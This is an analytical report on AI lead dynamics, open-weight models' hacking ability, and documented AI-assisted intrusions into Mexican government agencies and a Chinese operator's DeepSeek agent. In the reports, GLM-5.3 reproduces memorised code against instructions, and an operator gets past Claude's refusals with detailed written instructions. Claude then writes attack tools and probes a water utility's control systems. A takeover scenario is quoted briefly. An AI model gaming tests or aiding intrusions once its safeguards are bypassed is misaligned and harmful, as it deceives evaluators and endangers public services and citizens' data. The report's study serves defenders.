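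The disagreement may be about how strong the feedback is. In simulations for RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), leads either eroded, because technology spread and investing quickly was difficult, or grew from modest to extreme economic dominance once feedback passed a critical threshold. This feedback can arise without AI that improves itself, if a company's customers generate data that improve its models or if the company spends its profits on infrastructure that rivals can't afford. Because nobody knows the true values, the simulations covered a wide range of assumptions. They show that both patterns are possible, but not which one applies to the real world. RAND found that it is far more effective for a follower to act while the gap is small than to try to stop the leader later. That advice is of little use to a group of twenty people, because they can't build chip factories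 at any stage.

### Are the leaders speeding up?

On 5 November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an assessment that bears on how AI feeds back into AI research. METR had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the main findings at length. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.)

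METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the processing power used to make a model, had not caused the speed-up. It attributed roughly 80 per cent of the current speed-up to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

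Infobae also gives METR's reasons for caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow. METR gave very little weight to informal polls in which employees estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement more than they should.

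Whatever the motive for the redactions, they are an example of a leader keeping its best ideas private, much as Kokotajlo imagined in 2019. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He also cited safety, since faster rivals would increase the dangers METR worries about.

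Anthropic also had unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three that finished training between July and October. Infobae notes that METR's estimate is higher than Anthropic's earlier figure of 1.7 times because METR included unreleased models. Anyone who measures the gap using only public models, for example by comparing the best of them with open-weight models such as GLM-5.3, may therefore underestimate it.

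Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, by contrast reported in October that it had found no significant overall speed-up in its research, according to the Russian news article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* ("Google announces self-improving AI", 2026). AI wrote more than 75 per cent of the laboratory's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed human work. DeepMind's internal index of model quality had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before, but the difference was not statistically significant. The newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, was above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power.

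The two results are closer than they sound. DeepMind's index was rising about 30 per cent faster, at the bottom of METR's range for Anthropic, though the two indices differ and DeepMind could not rule out chance. Part of DeepMind's assessment rested on a survey of only 12 senior staff. By the end of November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was crediting recursive self-improvement for the laboratory's faster progress, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*. He gave no measurement in the interview to compare with the October figures.

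AI is probably speeding up research at one leading developer at least. This doesn't settle whether the leaders are pulling away, because METR compared Anthropic with its own past, not with its rivals. Suppose a leader is six months ahead when overall progress doubles. If it publishes all its new ideas, the follower also moves twice as fast and the lead falls to three months. If it keeps half of them private, the follower moves only as fast as before, so the lead starts at six months and grows by a year every year. Neither company has published even a rough figure for the share of ideas it keeps private, so outsiders can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

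### What this means for a lagging group

If leads shrink, a small group gets each new capability sooner. If defenders take nine months to adopt fixes, a five-month lead leaves the group an opening of about four months, and a 19-month lead leaves none. Faster research doesn't automatically make a hospital or a water company install fixes faster, so the state may not be able to shorten the adoption lag to match.

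The same group would also face a stronger opponent. In the example with 10 private ideas, the follower ends up only five months behind, but it lacks 40 ideas, up from 30. Those extra ideas help a defender who uses the best models well, but they don't protect a target that takes only a fixed level of skill to attack. The group reaches that level sooner than it would have without the speed-up.

Longer leads would generally help defenders, provided that the leader shares what it finds. If a developer keeps its discoveries to itself, a ministry has nothing to install. The developer can sometimes warn defenders without revealing its methods, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with the weaknesses in cryptography, but a poor state a long way from the developers may hear late or have no access to the models. A long lead also creates a danger to that state from the leader itself, next to which the lagging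 group would be a minor problem. In his review Kokotajlo pictured a corporation taking over the American government through "tech-enhanced lobbying, activism, and maybe some skullduggery" rather than war, usually after its own AI systems had taken over the corporation.

The group's AI tools would keep improving even if the leader's lead grew. In the worked example where half of all new ideas are private, the group falls further behind the leader every year, but it still gains 50 ideas a year, five times as many as before the speed-up.

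## GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3: how far open models trail the best

A small group that relies on downloadable models gets a capability only when a developer publishes a model that has it. In the summer of 2026 one of the main publishers was Z.ai, a Beijing company that researchers from Tsinghua University founded in 2019. It released GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August. Government institutes, independent researchers and one of Z.ai's American rivals tested the models against the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. They mostly estimated that the GLM models trailed by four to seven months on hacking. Estimates of the gap in general ability vary more, partly because people measure it in different ways.

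### A two-week delay

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reports that hackers were discussing it on Russian-language forums within days. Criminals who used to buy jailbreaks or stolen access to commercial models could now download a capable model and run it where no company could monitor or ban them.

On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that Z.ai wanted more time for safety tests because it judged the model to be so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Selected security partners got access first, in controlled environments.

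Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 but gave it more post-training, the stage in which a developer teaches a finished base model to do particular kinds of work. It set the model tasks in simulated workspaces and rewarded it for solving them. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, in the newsletter The Batch, Z.ai deliberately rewarded the discovery of flaws but did not expect the model to get so much better at exploiting them. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, the score rose from 24.4 to 54.4 per cent in about two months.

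The weights came out roughly on schedule. ilsoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* notes that the licence requires some companies that sell access to the model to pass a security review by Z.ai if their revenue is above a threshold. That might restrain a cloud provider, but not a criminal with a private copy. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, later recorded 410,074 downloads in a month and 37 compressed versions made by other people. Many of those downloads were probably automated, so they don't measure the number of users, but they do suggest that trying to withdraw the model would achieve little.

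In September researchers at Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had announced in April and given only to trusted defenders. The main result, reported in Kumari (2026), *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, was that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. The researchers also found GLM-5.3's safeguards weak. Anthropic sells a competing product, but Z.ai's own figures also suggest a small gap. Z.ai reported a score of 54.4 per cent for GLM-5.3, close to the 57.2 per cent that the American government had measured for Mythos Preview in July, though the two set-ups differed.

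Anyone could therefore download a model with close to Mythos Preview's skill at this task between four and five months after Anthropic announced it. Z.ai's delay added two weeks to the time available to prepare. Two weeks could be enough for a software company with early access to fix a few serious bugs, but it is very little for ordinary British firms, most of which have no policy of installing updates within two weeks.

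### Turning a gap into months

The simplest way to measure how far an open model trails is to find an older closed model that does about as well and count the months between their releases. If an open model released in June matches a closed one released in February, the gap is four months. The count depends on which test is used, and the two models' scores are rarely identical.

Researchers who want to combine many tests use a statistical model called item response theory. It gives every model an ability, A, and every task a difficulty, D, and estimates both from the record of which models solved which tasks. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten:

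odds of solving a task = 10^((A − D) / 400)

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of solving it. If its ability is 100 points above the difficulty, the chance is 64 per cent, and at 400 points above it is 91 per cent. This shared scale lets researchers compare models that took different tests, provided the tests overlap enough. They then look for the date when the best closed model had the same ability as the open model.

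The gap in months depends on how fast the frontier has been advancing. An open model that is 200 points behind trails by four months if the frontier has been gaining 50 points a month, and by eight months if it has been gaining 25. The gap in months can therefore shrink while the gap in ability grows, as in Kokotajlo's corrected argument about leads.

Some analysts instead set fixed scores on each test and measure the time between the first closed model to pass a score and the first open one. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several such scores on 12 September 2024, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 passed them on 20 January 2025, 4.3 months later. This method only counts scores that an open model has already reached, so it measures how long past leads lasted, while a defender would rather know how long today's lead will last. Leaving out the scores that no open model has reached could make the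 gap look shorter than it is, so the analysts date each gap to the open model's release, which at least makes today's figure comparable with past ones.

### The figures

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of general ability. In October 2025 it found that the best open-weight models trailed the state of the art by an average of three months, or about seven points on this index. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the average gap since January had risen to four months and eight points.

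The change in points means less than it seems to, because Epoch's scale had evidently moved. In October 2025 seven points was about the distance between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, but in Epoch AI's May data those two models were less than three points apart. Scores for single models are also uncertain. The open model Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 (interval 148.4 to 159.3). Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5 (interval 150.8 to 161.4). The two could be equally good, or several points apart in either direction. Noise this large could easily produce a change from three months to four.

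*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, measured only hacking ability. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as taking a program apart to see how it works or breaking a piece of cryptography. Eighteen of the tasks suited people with a technical background but little security experience, and eight needed an expert with at least ten years of experience. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model five months older.

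AISI also used simulated company networks, where a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. The one it reports in detail has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 on average got as far as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. AISI combined the two kinds of test to get its range of four to seven months. In internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, it had found gaps of six to ten months.

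In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI compared the model with American models on hacking, software, science and mathematics. Like AISI, CAISI found that GLM-5.2's hacking ability is similar to that of Opus 4.6. Overall, though, CAISI found it only level with GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025. In May, CAISI (2026) had estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the frontier by about eight months overall.

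CAISI estimated in September that GLM-5.3 was around four months behind the leading American systems on hacking, The Straits Times reported in *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. But in October, Epoch's Barry estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that it was six to seven months behind the closed frontier.

An analysis of 17 benchmarks in the spring of 2026, using about 110 timed races of the kind described above, found that open models trailed by four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and by eight to ten months on those with private questions. Both gaps were smallest around the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and had grown since.

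| Source | Date | What the tests covered | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | 3 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 |
| CAISI | May 2026 | General ability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General ability, GLM-5.2 | about 6 |
| Analysis of 17 benchmarks | Spring 2026 | Public tests | 4–6 |
| Analysis of 17 benchmarks | Spring 2026 | Private tests | 8–10 |
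| AISI | 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 |
| CAISI | September 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | about 4 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |

The hacking gap narrowed between 2025 and July 2026 on AISI's tests, while the general gap held steady or widened on the other tests. This fits what Z.ai says about GLM-5.3, since a developer that trains a model hard on one skill can catch up faster on that skill than on others. The last two rows are not evidence of a trend, because they come from different organisations using different sets of tests on the same model.

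### Why the figures differ

Test leakage is one cause. Developers train models on internet text that may include a public benchmark's questions and answers, and they may also tune a model until it does well on a well-known test. Either practice raises the score more than the underlying ability. The results for GLM-5.2 look like an example. It scored 75.3 per cent on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real programming problems, less than six points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private, it scored 41.7 per cent, 36 points behind GPT-5.5.

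That contrast may also arise because good models are bunched near the top of SWE-Bench Verified, which makes them hard to tell apart, and PortBench may be harder. But there is more direct evidence that GLM-5.3 reproduces code from memory. In a test, the security firm Irregular told the model not to do this, but it repeatedly did so and reached correct answers that way. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) and the Straits Times both covered the finding.

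Private tests can also make the gap look larger than it is. Testers don't want to send secret questions to a Chinese developer, so they often have outside companies run the open models, and small faults in how those companies run a model can lower its score. Closed developers have also had some access to some of the private benchmarks, which can favor their models. CAISI avoided the hosting problem by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers, and it still found the large deficit on PortBench. The lag in general ability on unfamiliar work is probably more than four months, though eight to ten may be too high an estimate.

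Memorised answers can sometimes help a small group attack a state, because much of the software a ministry runs has publicly documented flaws. A model that can reproduce an old exploit is more dangerous to an organisation that never installed the fix, even though it is no better at original research.

AISI also found a larger gap on long tasks in its simulated networks than on short tasks. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first eleven steps and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long task, and it puts less weight on these results because it has only a few networks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows a similar pattern, with Kimi K3 reaching step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13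 long attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical set.

Open models trail closed ones most on long tasks, but they are catching up there too. According to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, every publicly tested model scored zero on its suite of long scenarios at the end of 2025. Closed models began to solve some early in 2026, and by the summer the open model Kimi K3 could solve some too.

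All these figures also leave out frontier models that nobody outside the developer has tested, so they probably understate the leaders' lead. Tech Jacks Solutions, summarising Epoch's May analysis, reports that the true lag may therefore exceed four months.

### The case that leads wear away

If the gap is only a few months, a leader has little time to benefit from a new capability before everyone has it. Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, is one reason followers can catch up quickly. They don't need the leader's weights or research notes, only enough access to its model to ask questions. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 may be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Axios. Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment.

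Distillation could be less useful for hacking because a follower can only imitate answers it can obtain, and American developers block many requests for exploits in the versions they sell to the public. The Decoder suggests that this may explain why Kimi K3 failed to run its own code on any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, while the best closed models succeeded on an average of 20. The explanation is plausible but untested, and open models soon got past any such limit. Within weeks of that result, GLM-5.3 was building complete exploits, which Z.ai credits to its own training environments.

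Published methods also help followers. Z.ai's developers have described their training techniques in a technical report, and The Batch explains them in some detail, including the use of AI agents to build practice environments. GLM-5.3 started from the same base model as GLM-5.2, so another developer could also start from the published weights and train them further. A group of twenty people could afford some of this further training, though it could never afford to train the base model.

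Open models are also cheap to run. AISI compared the cost of getting the same work done at the prices that developers advertise:

| Comparison | Closed model | Open model |
|---|---|---|
| One full run at the 32-step network attack | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: $46 |
| One full run at the 32-step network attack | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 |
| Average task that both models always solve | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
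| Average task that both models always solve | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 |

GLM-5.2 cost roughly half as much as the closed models on the long attack and 40 per cent as much on the short tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro was 45 times cheaper than Opus 4.5 on tasks that both could do, but it got much less far on the network for its $1.19. AISI rented the open models from other providers, so the real costs may vary.

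Low prices let an attacker make up for a model's unreliability by running it many times. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten runs at the 32-step attack. If each run has an independent 10 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in n runs is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which passes 90 per cent at 22 runs. At a guessed price of $100 a run, that would cost $2,200. This calculation overstates the attacker's chances against a defended network, because the simulated network has no defenders and failed attempts raise no alarm. On a real network, the third or fourth clumsy attempt might get the group locked out. Repetition also helps little when the chance of success is close to zero, so cheap models are most useful against weakly defended targets.

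Running such a model privately is harder than downloading it. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, which at one byte each take up about 750 gigabytes of memory, more than twenty times what a powerful home graphics card holds. A group could rent machines with enough memory by the hour, but the rental company may ask for identification. Compressed versions need less memory but are usually somewhat less capable.

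Finally, publishing a model's weights is irreversible. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, repair safeguards and withdraw the model. AISI points out that developers permanently lose these options once the weights are public. If a follower stops publishing or falls further behind, everyone still has the last model it released.

Defenders also gain from this. Axios reports that in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the site where developers share open models, Hugging Face's staff used GLM-5.2 to investigate because the safeguards on American models had blocked their requests. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 flaws in other people's software. Critics accept that open models help defenders but doubt that they help defenders as much as they help attackers. One critic, quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability.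 On safety, it didn't*, argued that a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. That seems right to me only for defenders that adapt as slowly as a hospital.

### The reply: computing power

People who expect leaders to stay ahead can accept nearly all of this and still argue that weights are only part of what makes a leader powerful. A company with far more chips can run more copies of its model, let each copy work for longer, and train the next one sooner. It also has unreleased models.

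Z.ai's own results support part of this reply. ExploitGym is a set of 869 tasks in which a model must build working attacks. The model card gives the number solved within two hours and within six:

| Model | Solved in 2 hours | Solved in 6 hours | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 29 | 39 | 34% |
| GLM-5.3 | 105 | 130 | 24% |
| Anthropic's Fable 5 | 181 | 247 | 36% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 216 | 293 | 36% |

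GLM-5.3 solved more than three times as many tasks as its predecessor, but the two American models each solved about twice as many as GLM-5.3. The American models also gained more from the extra four hours. If that holds more widely, computing power helps better models more, so a rich leader benefits both from having more of it and from using it better. These results come from single runs, though, and the developer was not neutral, since it was testing its own product against its rivals. On CyberGym, a public test of finding known flaws, GLM-5.3 came first with 84.5 per cent, but the American models were within a point of it and scores may be close to the highest the test allows.

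The computing-power objection is strongest in a contest between developers, or between states that have developers on their side. There the follower must outdo an opponent who is also improving, and a gap of four months with a twentieth of the chips could be hopeless. The objection is much weaker when the target is a provincial water company that may not use AI in its defence. The leader's computing power protects such a target only indirectly, when the leader finds flaws in widely used software and the makers issue fixes. Anthropic's trusted defenders, for example, found more than 10,000 flaws with Mythos Preview.

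Governments could try to lengthen the gap by restricting releases. According to The Next Web, the White House had a voluntary framework by August for reviewing certain closed frontier models for hacking risks, but it did not cover open ones. Z.ai chose to wait two weeks, and no rule obliges the next developer to wait that long. A restriction in one country would not remove models people have already downloaded, and it probably would not stop developers elsewhere from publishing theirs.

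A shortage of skilled users may slow attackers more than a shortage of good models. Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint told Axios in June that many of the AI-written exploits seen in real attacks "just aren't that good", and that hackers' skill at using AI at scale had not caught up with their desire to use it that way. GLM-5.3 reduces the skill required. Kumari reports that in one of Anthropic's tests, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two known flaws into a working exploit for $20.40, after eight hours of its own work and 20 minutes of human attention. The human in that test was a professional security researcher, who knew which flaws to pick and could tell whether the result worked.

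## One operator against nine Mexican government agencies

Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, someone broke into nine Mexican government organisations with the help of two commercial AI models. Gambit Security, an Israeli company, found evidence of the attack online, including the attacker's conversations with one of the models. It published a summary in February and a technical report in April. The conversations make this one of the best-documented cases of AI multiplying what very few people can do against a government.

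### What the attacker took

The security company SOCRadar summarised the technical report in SOCRadar's *Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026), which lists the victims:

| Organisation | What the attacker reportedly took or reached |
|---|---|
| Federal tax authority | 195 million taxpayer records, 52 million directory records, 305 servers |
| Mexico City civil registry | About 220 million civil records |
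| State of Mexico | 15.5 million vehicle records, 3.6 million property-owner records |
| Jalisco state government | 50,000 patient records, 17,000 records of domestic violence victims, 37 database servers |
| National electoral institute | 13,800 voter card records |
| Michoacán state government | 2.28 million property records, 2,000 user accounts |
| Monterrey water utility | 3,500 procurement records, 5,000 suppliers' bids |
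| Tamaulipas state government | The directory that manages staff accounts |
| Mexico City health department | An email server |

These figures count records rather than people. Mexico has about 130 million inhabitants, so the 195 million taxpayer records must include companies, duplicates or people who have died. In February Gambit put the stolen data at 150 gigabytes. That averages about 300 characters for each of the nearly 490 million records in the table, enough for a name, an address and an identity number but not for a tax history. Either the attacker compressed the files, or the volume grew after February, or most of the records were very short. One of the smaller sets, on domestic violence victims in Jalisco, may contain the records that could do the most harm to an individual.

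### Where the accounts conflict

Gambit, which sells security services, published its findings alongside an announcement that it had raised $61 million from investors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hacker used Anthropic's Claude AI to steal Mexican government data* (2026). It had an obvious interest in a dramatic story, as did the other security companies that have written about the case.

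The security company Trend Micro, which was already tracking the same attacker, independently confirmed part of this account after finding a server the attacker had failed to secure. *Vibe Hacking* describes conversations on that server that show break-ins at six Mexican government bodies between 27 December and 4 January. This is good evidence for the break-ins and the use of AI, but Trend Micro gives no count of stolen records, so the 195 million figure still depends on Gambit's reading of the attacker's files.

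Reports differ on the number of victims. Paganini (2026), in *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies*, gave the early count of ten agencies and a financial institution. Summaries of the April report give nine organisations. Trend Micro's count of six is compatible with either total because it covers only the first nine days.

Nobody has identified the attacker. SOCRadar and Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) describe a single operator. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* instead describes a small group, and Trend Micro leaves both possibilities open. If five people shared the work, AI multiplied each person's efforts much less than if one person did it all.

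Mexican authorities admitted almost nothing. The tax authority told reporters that it had reviewed its access logs and found no evidence of a breach, but clean logs are weak evidence because the attacker had asked for help deleting them. The electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access in recent months, and Jalisco said the attack had affected only federal networks. Monterrey's water utility said it had detected no intrusion in the second half of 2025. That may be true, but Dragos' *AI in the Breach* dates the break-in to January 2026. Gambit had brought in Dragos, an industrial security company, to examine this part of the attack.

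Mexico's digital agency was more open about what appears to be a separate leak in early 2026. According to TV Azteca, it acknowledged that the intruders had used valid usernames and passwords, and that some of the systems were more than 20 years old.

### How the operator used the two models

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent, which can write commands and run them itself. The operator sent it 1,088 prompts over 34 sessions, and it executed 5,317 commands, about five per prompt. SOCRadar reports that Claude Code generated about 75 per cent of the commands run on the victims' machines.

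Claude refused at first. The operator claimed to be doing authorised security testing, but the request to delete logs undermined that claim, since honest testers document everything they do. The operator then stopped arguing and supplied detailed written instructions, which got past the safeguards. About 40 minutes after the first refusal, the operator was running code on a tax authority server. Claude still refused some requests later in the campaign. Anthropic banned the accounts after investigating Gambit's findings.

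The second model was GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had released in April 2025 and had since replaced with better models. A custom program collected information from the 305 tax authority servers and sent it to GPT-4.1, which produced 2,597 reports on what each server did and what might be worth attacking next. The operator then used these reports to direct Claude. If a skilled analyst needed an hour for each server, which is only a guess, reading the same information would have taken nearly eight working weeks.

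This half of the operation is the more useful evidence about lagging AI. Sorting configuration files is routine work that a good-enough model can do in bulk, and there is no sign that the operator needed a better one. OpenAI told the Los Angeles Times that its tools had refused the hacker's attempts to break its rules. That is hard to reconcile with 2,597 reports, unless OpenAI meant only the openly malicious requests, since a request to summarise a server's settings can look innocent.

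Claude also saved the operator a lot of programming. Dragos examined more than 350 files from the attack, most of them malicious scripts that the AI had written. One was a 17,000-line program with 49 modules, all built on publicly known techniques. Another, for controlling the victims' machines remotely, went from a basic version to a polished one within two days. Dragos estimates that Claude cut such work from days or weeks to hours.

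At the water utility, Claude supplied knowledge as well as speed. The operator had shown no interest in industrial equipment and no real understanding of it. While mapping the office network, Claude identified a server that linked that network to the systems that monitor and run the plant, and rated the server a valuable target. It then researched the manufacturer's documentation and tried a long list of passwords. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker had reached the control systems.

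The operator took an active part, however. SOCRadar traces the preparations back to November 2025, and Trend Micro found that the operator interrupted and corrected the agent when it went off course. Nobody knows how far the same person would have got with conventional tools. SOCRadar thinks an operation this large would ordinarily need several people. That is plausible, but it is a security company's estimate, and the attack records contain nothing to compare it with.

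Claude was one of the leading models at the time, so the hands-on half of the attack did not use a lagging system. By June 2026 it could have used one, since GLM-5.2 was about as good at short hacking tasks as a Claude model from February.

### Why the agencies fell

The operator used tailored attack code for 20 already catalogued software flaws. Some of the agencies ran systems that their makers no longer supported. Passwords that worked on one machine often worked on others, and at least one state government stored passwords as readable text. Once inside, the operator could often move between machines with few obstacles. SOCRadar, Check Point and Dragos all say that the operator used familiar techniques at a new speed.

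The same operator, using the same two models, did much worse against better-maintained systems. SOCRadar credits the Monterrey water utility's patching and password practices with stopping the attacker from spreading through its network, although Dragos still calls the compromise of the office systems significant. Trend Micro saw the attacker get stuck at other victims with strong security because the agent found no route onward. It concludes that AI agents "cannot conjure vulnerabilities and misconfigurations".

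This is about as close as the case comes to an experiment, since the attacker stayed the same and the defences varied. The comparison is imperfect because the operator may have put less effort into the targets that held, or moved on quickly because other agencies were so easy to breach. Still, it suggests that the target's condition mattered more than the model's rank. Many of these flaws already had fixes, and they were exploitable before the operator had either model. A ministry could have closed many of them with ordinary maintenance, without any AI.

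Trend Micro's reassurance may not last, because the best models can now find flaws that nobody knew about, including some that had been in widely used software for decades. Check Point Research describes one in the operating system OpenBSD that was 27 years old when Claude Mythos Preview found it. Even a well-maintained agency can't patch a flaw that only the attacker knows about, so the quality of the attacker's model would matter much more against such an agency than it did in the Mexican attacks.

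### What the operator gained

As far as anyone knows, the operator gained nothing politically. Nobody has reported a demand, a concession or a change in any agency's conduct that would benefit the operator. Check Point describes the campaign as financially motivated. Gambit's researchers did not think a foreign government was behind it, and could not say what, if anything, the operator had done with the stolen identities.

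The operator did build something that could make money, a live connection to the tax authority's data and a system for forging tax certificates that looked genuine because they contained current official information. This gave one person an alarming amount of access to information, but the tax inspectors still took their orders from the government.

Gambit's chief strategy officer, Curtis Simpson, said in a company blog post quoted by Live Science that the attackers could have erased the data and left the systems beyond recovery. A believable threat to do so might have given the operator a great deal of leverage, because a government that loses its tax records loses part of its ability to raise money. That would depend on whether the agencies had good backups, which no outsider has reported on.

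Threatening to publish the data looks weaker. When Gambit made the breach public, the tax authority and the electoral institute said they had found no evidence of it. A government that can easily deny a breach has little reason to pay for silence, even if publication would be terrible for the people in the files.

Unit 42, the research team of the American security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a similar later campaign against a transport organisation, federal ministries in Mexico, and water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador, with servers still active in June 2026. Unit 42 saw the attackers repeatedly fail to copy sensitive files and try a series of numbered scripts, apparently written with AI, until they succeeded. It is unclear whether the operator from the earlier breach was involved, but these attackers were also after data. CloudSEK, another security company that investigated the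 campaign, notes that some institutions dispute the attackers' claims about what they took, especially the sizes of the databases.

### A weaker model working alone

The operator in Mexico directed the AI closely. In July 2026, Unit 42 reported on a Chinese-speaking operator in Zhuhai who tried to hand over much more of the job to the AI. This operator connected a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek to an open-source agent program and gave it orders through Telegram.

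Unit 42 recovered the log of one session from May and found a single initial task in it, with no further instructions. The agent first chose a software product with a known flaw and found 84 installations on the internet. Only one ran a vulnerable version, and its settings blocked the attack. The agent concluded that the product was too rare to pursue. It then compared ten families of software, looked for published attack code and chose a workflow tool with 647,017 installations worldwide, 25,209 of them in China.

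The agent sampled about 100 of the Chinese ones and checked roughly 40 more closely, probably to save computing costs. Three ran vulnerable versions. The attack needed an upload form that worked without a login, but all the forms the agent found required one. It scanned more than 50 further targets without finding a suitable one, and the log ends there.

The operator had more success by hand. Working separately from the agent, they stole data from three organisations, ran commands on 11 other systems, and spent several days attacking a government body in Malaysia. Unit 42 counted more than 460 targets across the manual and automated work, so the 14 confirmed successes, all manual, are about 3 per cent of them. The number of targets could be higher, because the operator had deleted a file listing an unknown number of others.

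Unit 42 nonetheless thinks the attack only narrowly failed, because owners with looser settings would have been vulnerable. That seems fair, but judging by this session, the agent was good at choosing targets and poor at breaking into them. Unit 42 says the agent did hundreds of hours of target analysis in minutes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* also describes the impact as limited.

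The two cases differ in too many ways to show that DeepSeek's model failed where Claude succeeded because it was weaker. A person corrected Claude over more than a thousand prompts, and the agencies it attacked had known weaknesses and reused passwords. DeepSeek's model received one instruction and targeted a sample of strangers' servers, and the login requirement would have stopped any attacker using the same method. A stronger model might have found a way around the login requirement, but nobody tested that.

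The agent also exposed its operator. When the operator asked it through Telegram to start a file server, it ran the server from the operator's home folder instead of an isolated one. This left the attack tools, target lists, access keys and session logs open to anyone who looked, including Unit 42. The operator had otherwise been fairly careful, deleting files after use and limiting what the AI tools stored. A small group that hands its work to an agent therefore takes on a risk that a patient human hacker would not, although a better agent would presumably make such mistakes less often.

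Carelessness exposed the attackers in the Mexican campaigns too. Check Point says that every AI-assisted operation in its review came to light through the attackers' mistakes or an AI company's monitoring, and none through the victims' defences. That should worry governments, because the known cases may be the clumsy ones. A careful group running an open-weight model on its own machines would not be exposed in either way.

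### Why hackers choose a cheaper model

The Zhuhai operator also set up Western models, including OpenAI's. OpenAI confirmed to Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests and that it had disabled an account it believes is linked to the campaign. Unit 42 thinks the operator probably chose DeepSeek because it was the most permissive option. DeepSeek's weights are public, but the operator used the company's own online service, so DeepSeek could have cut off access.

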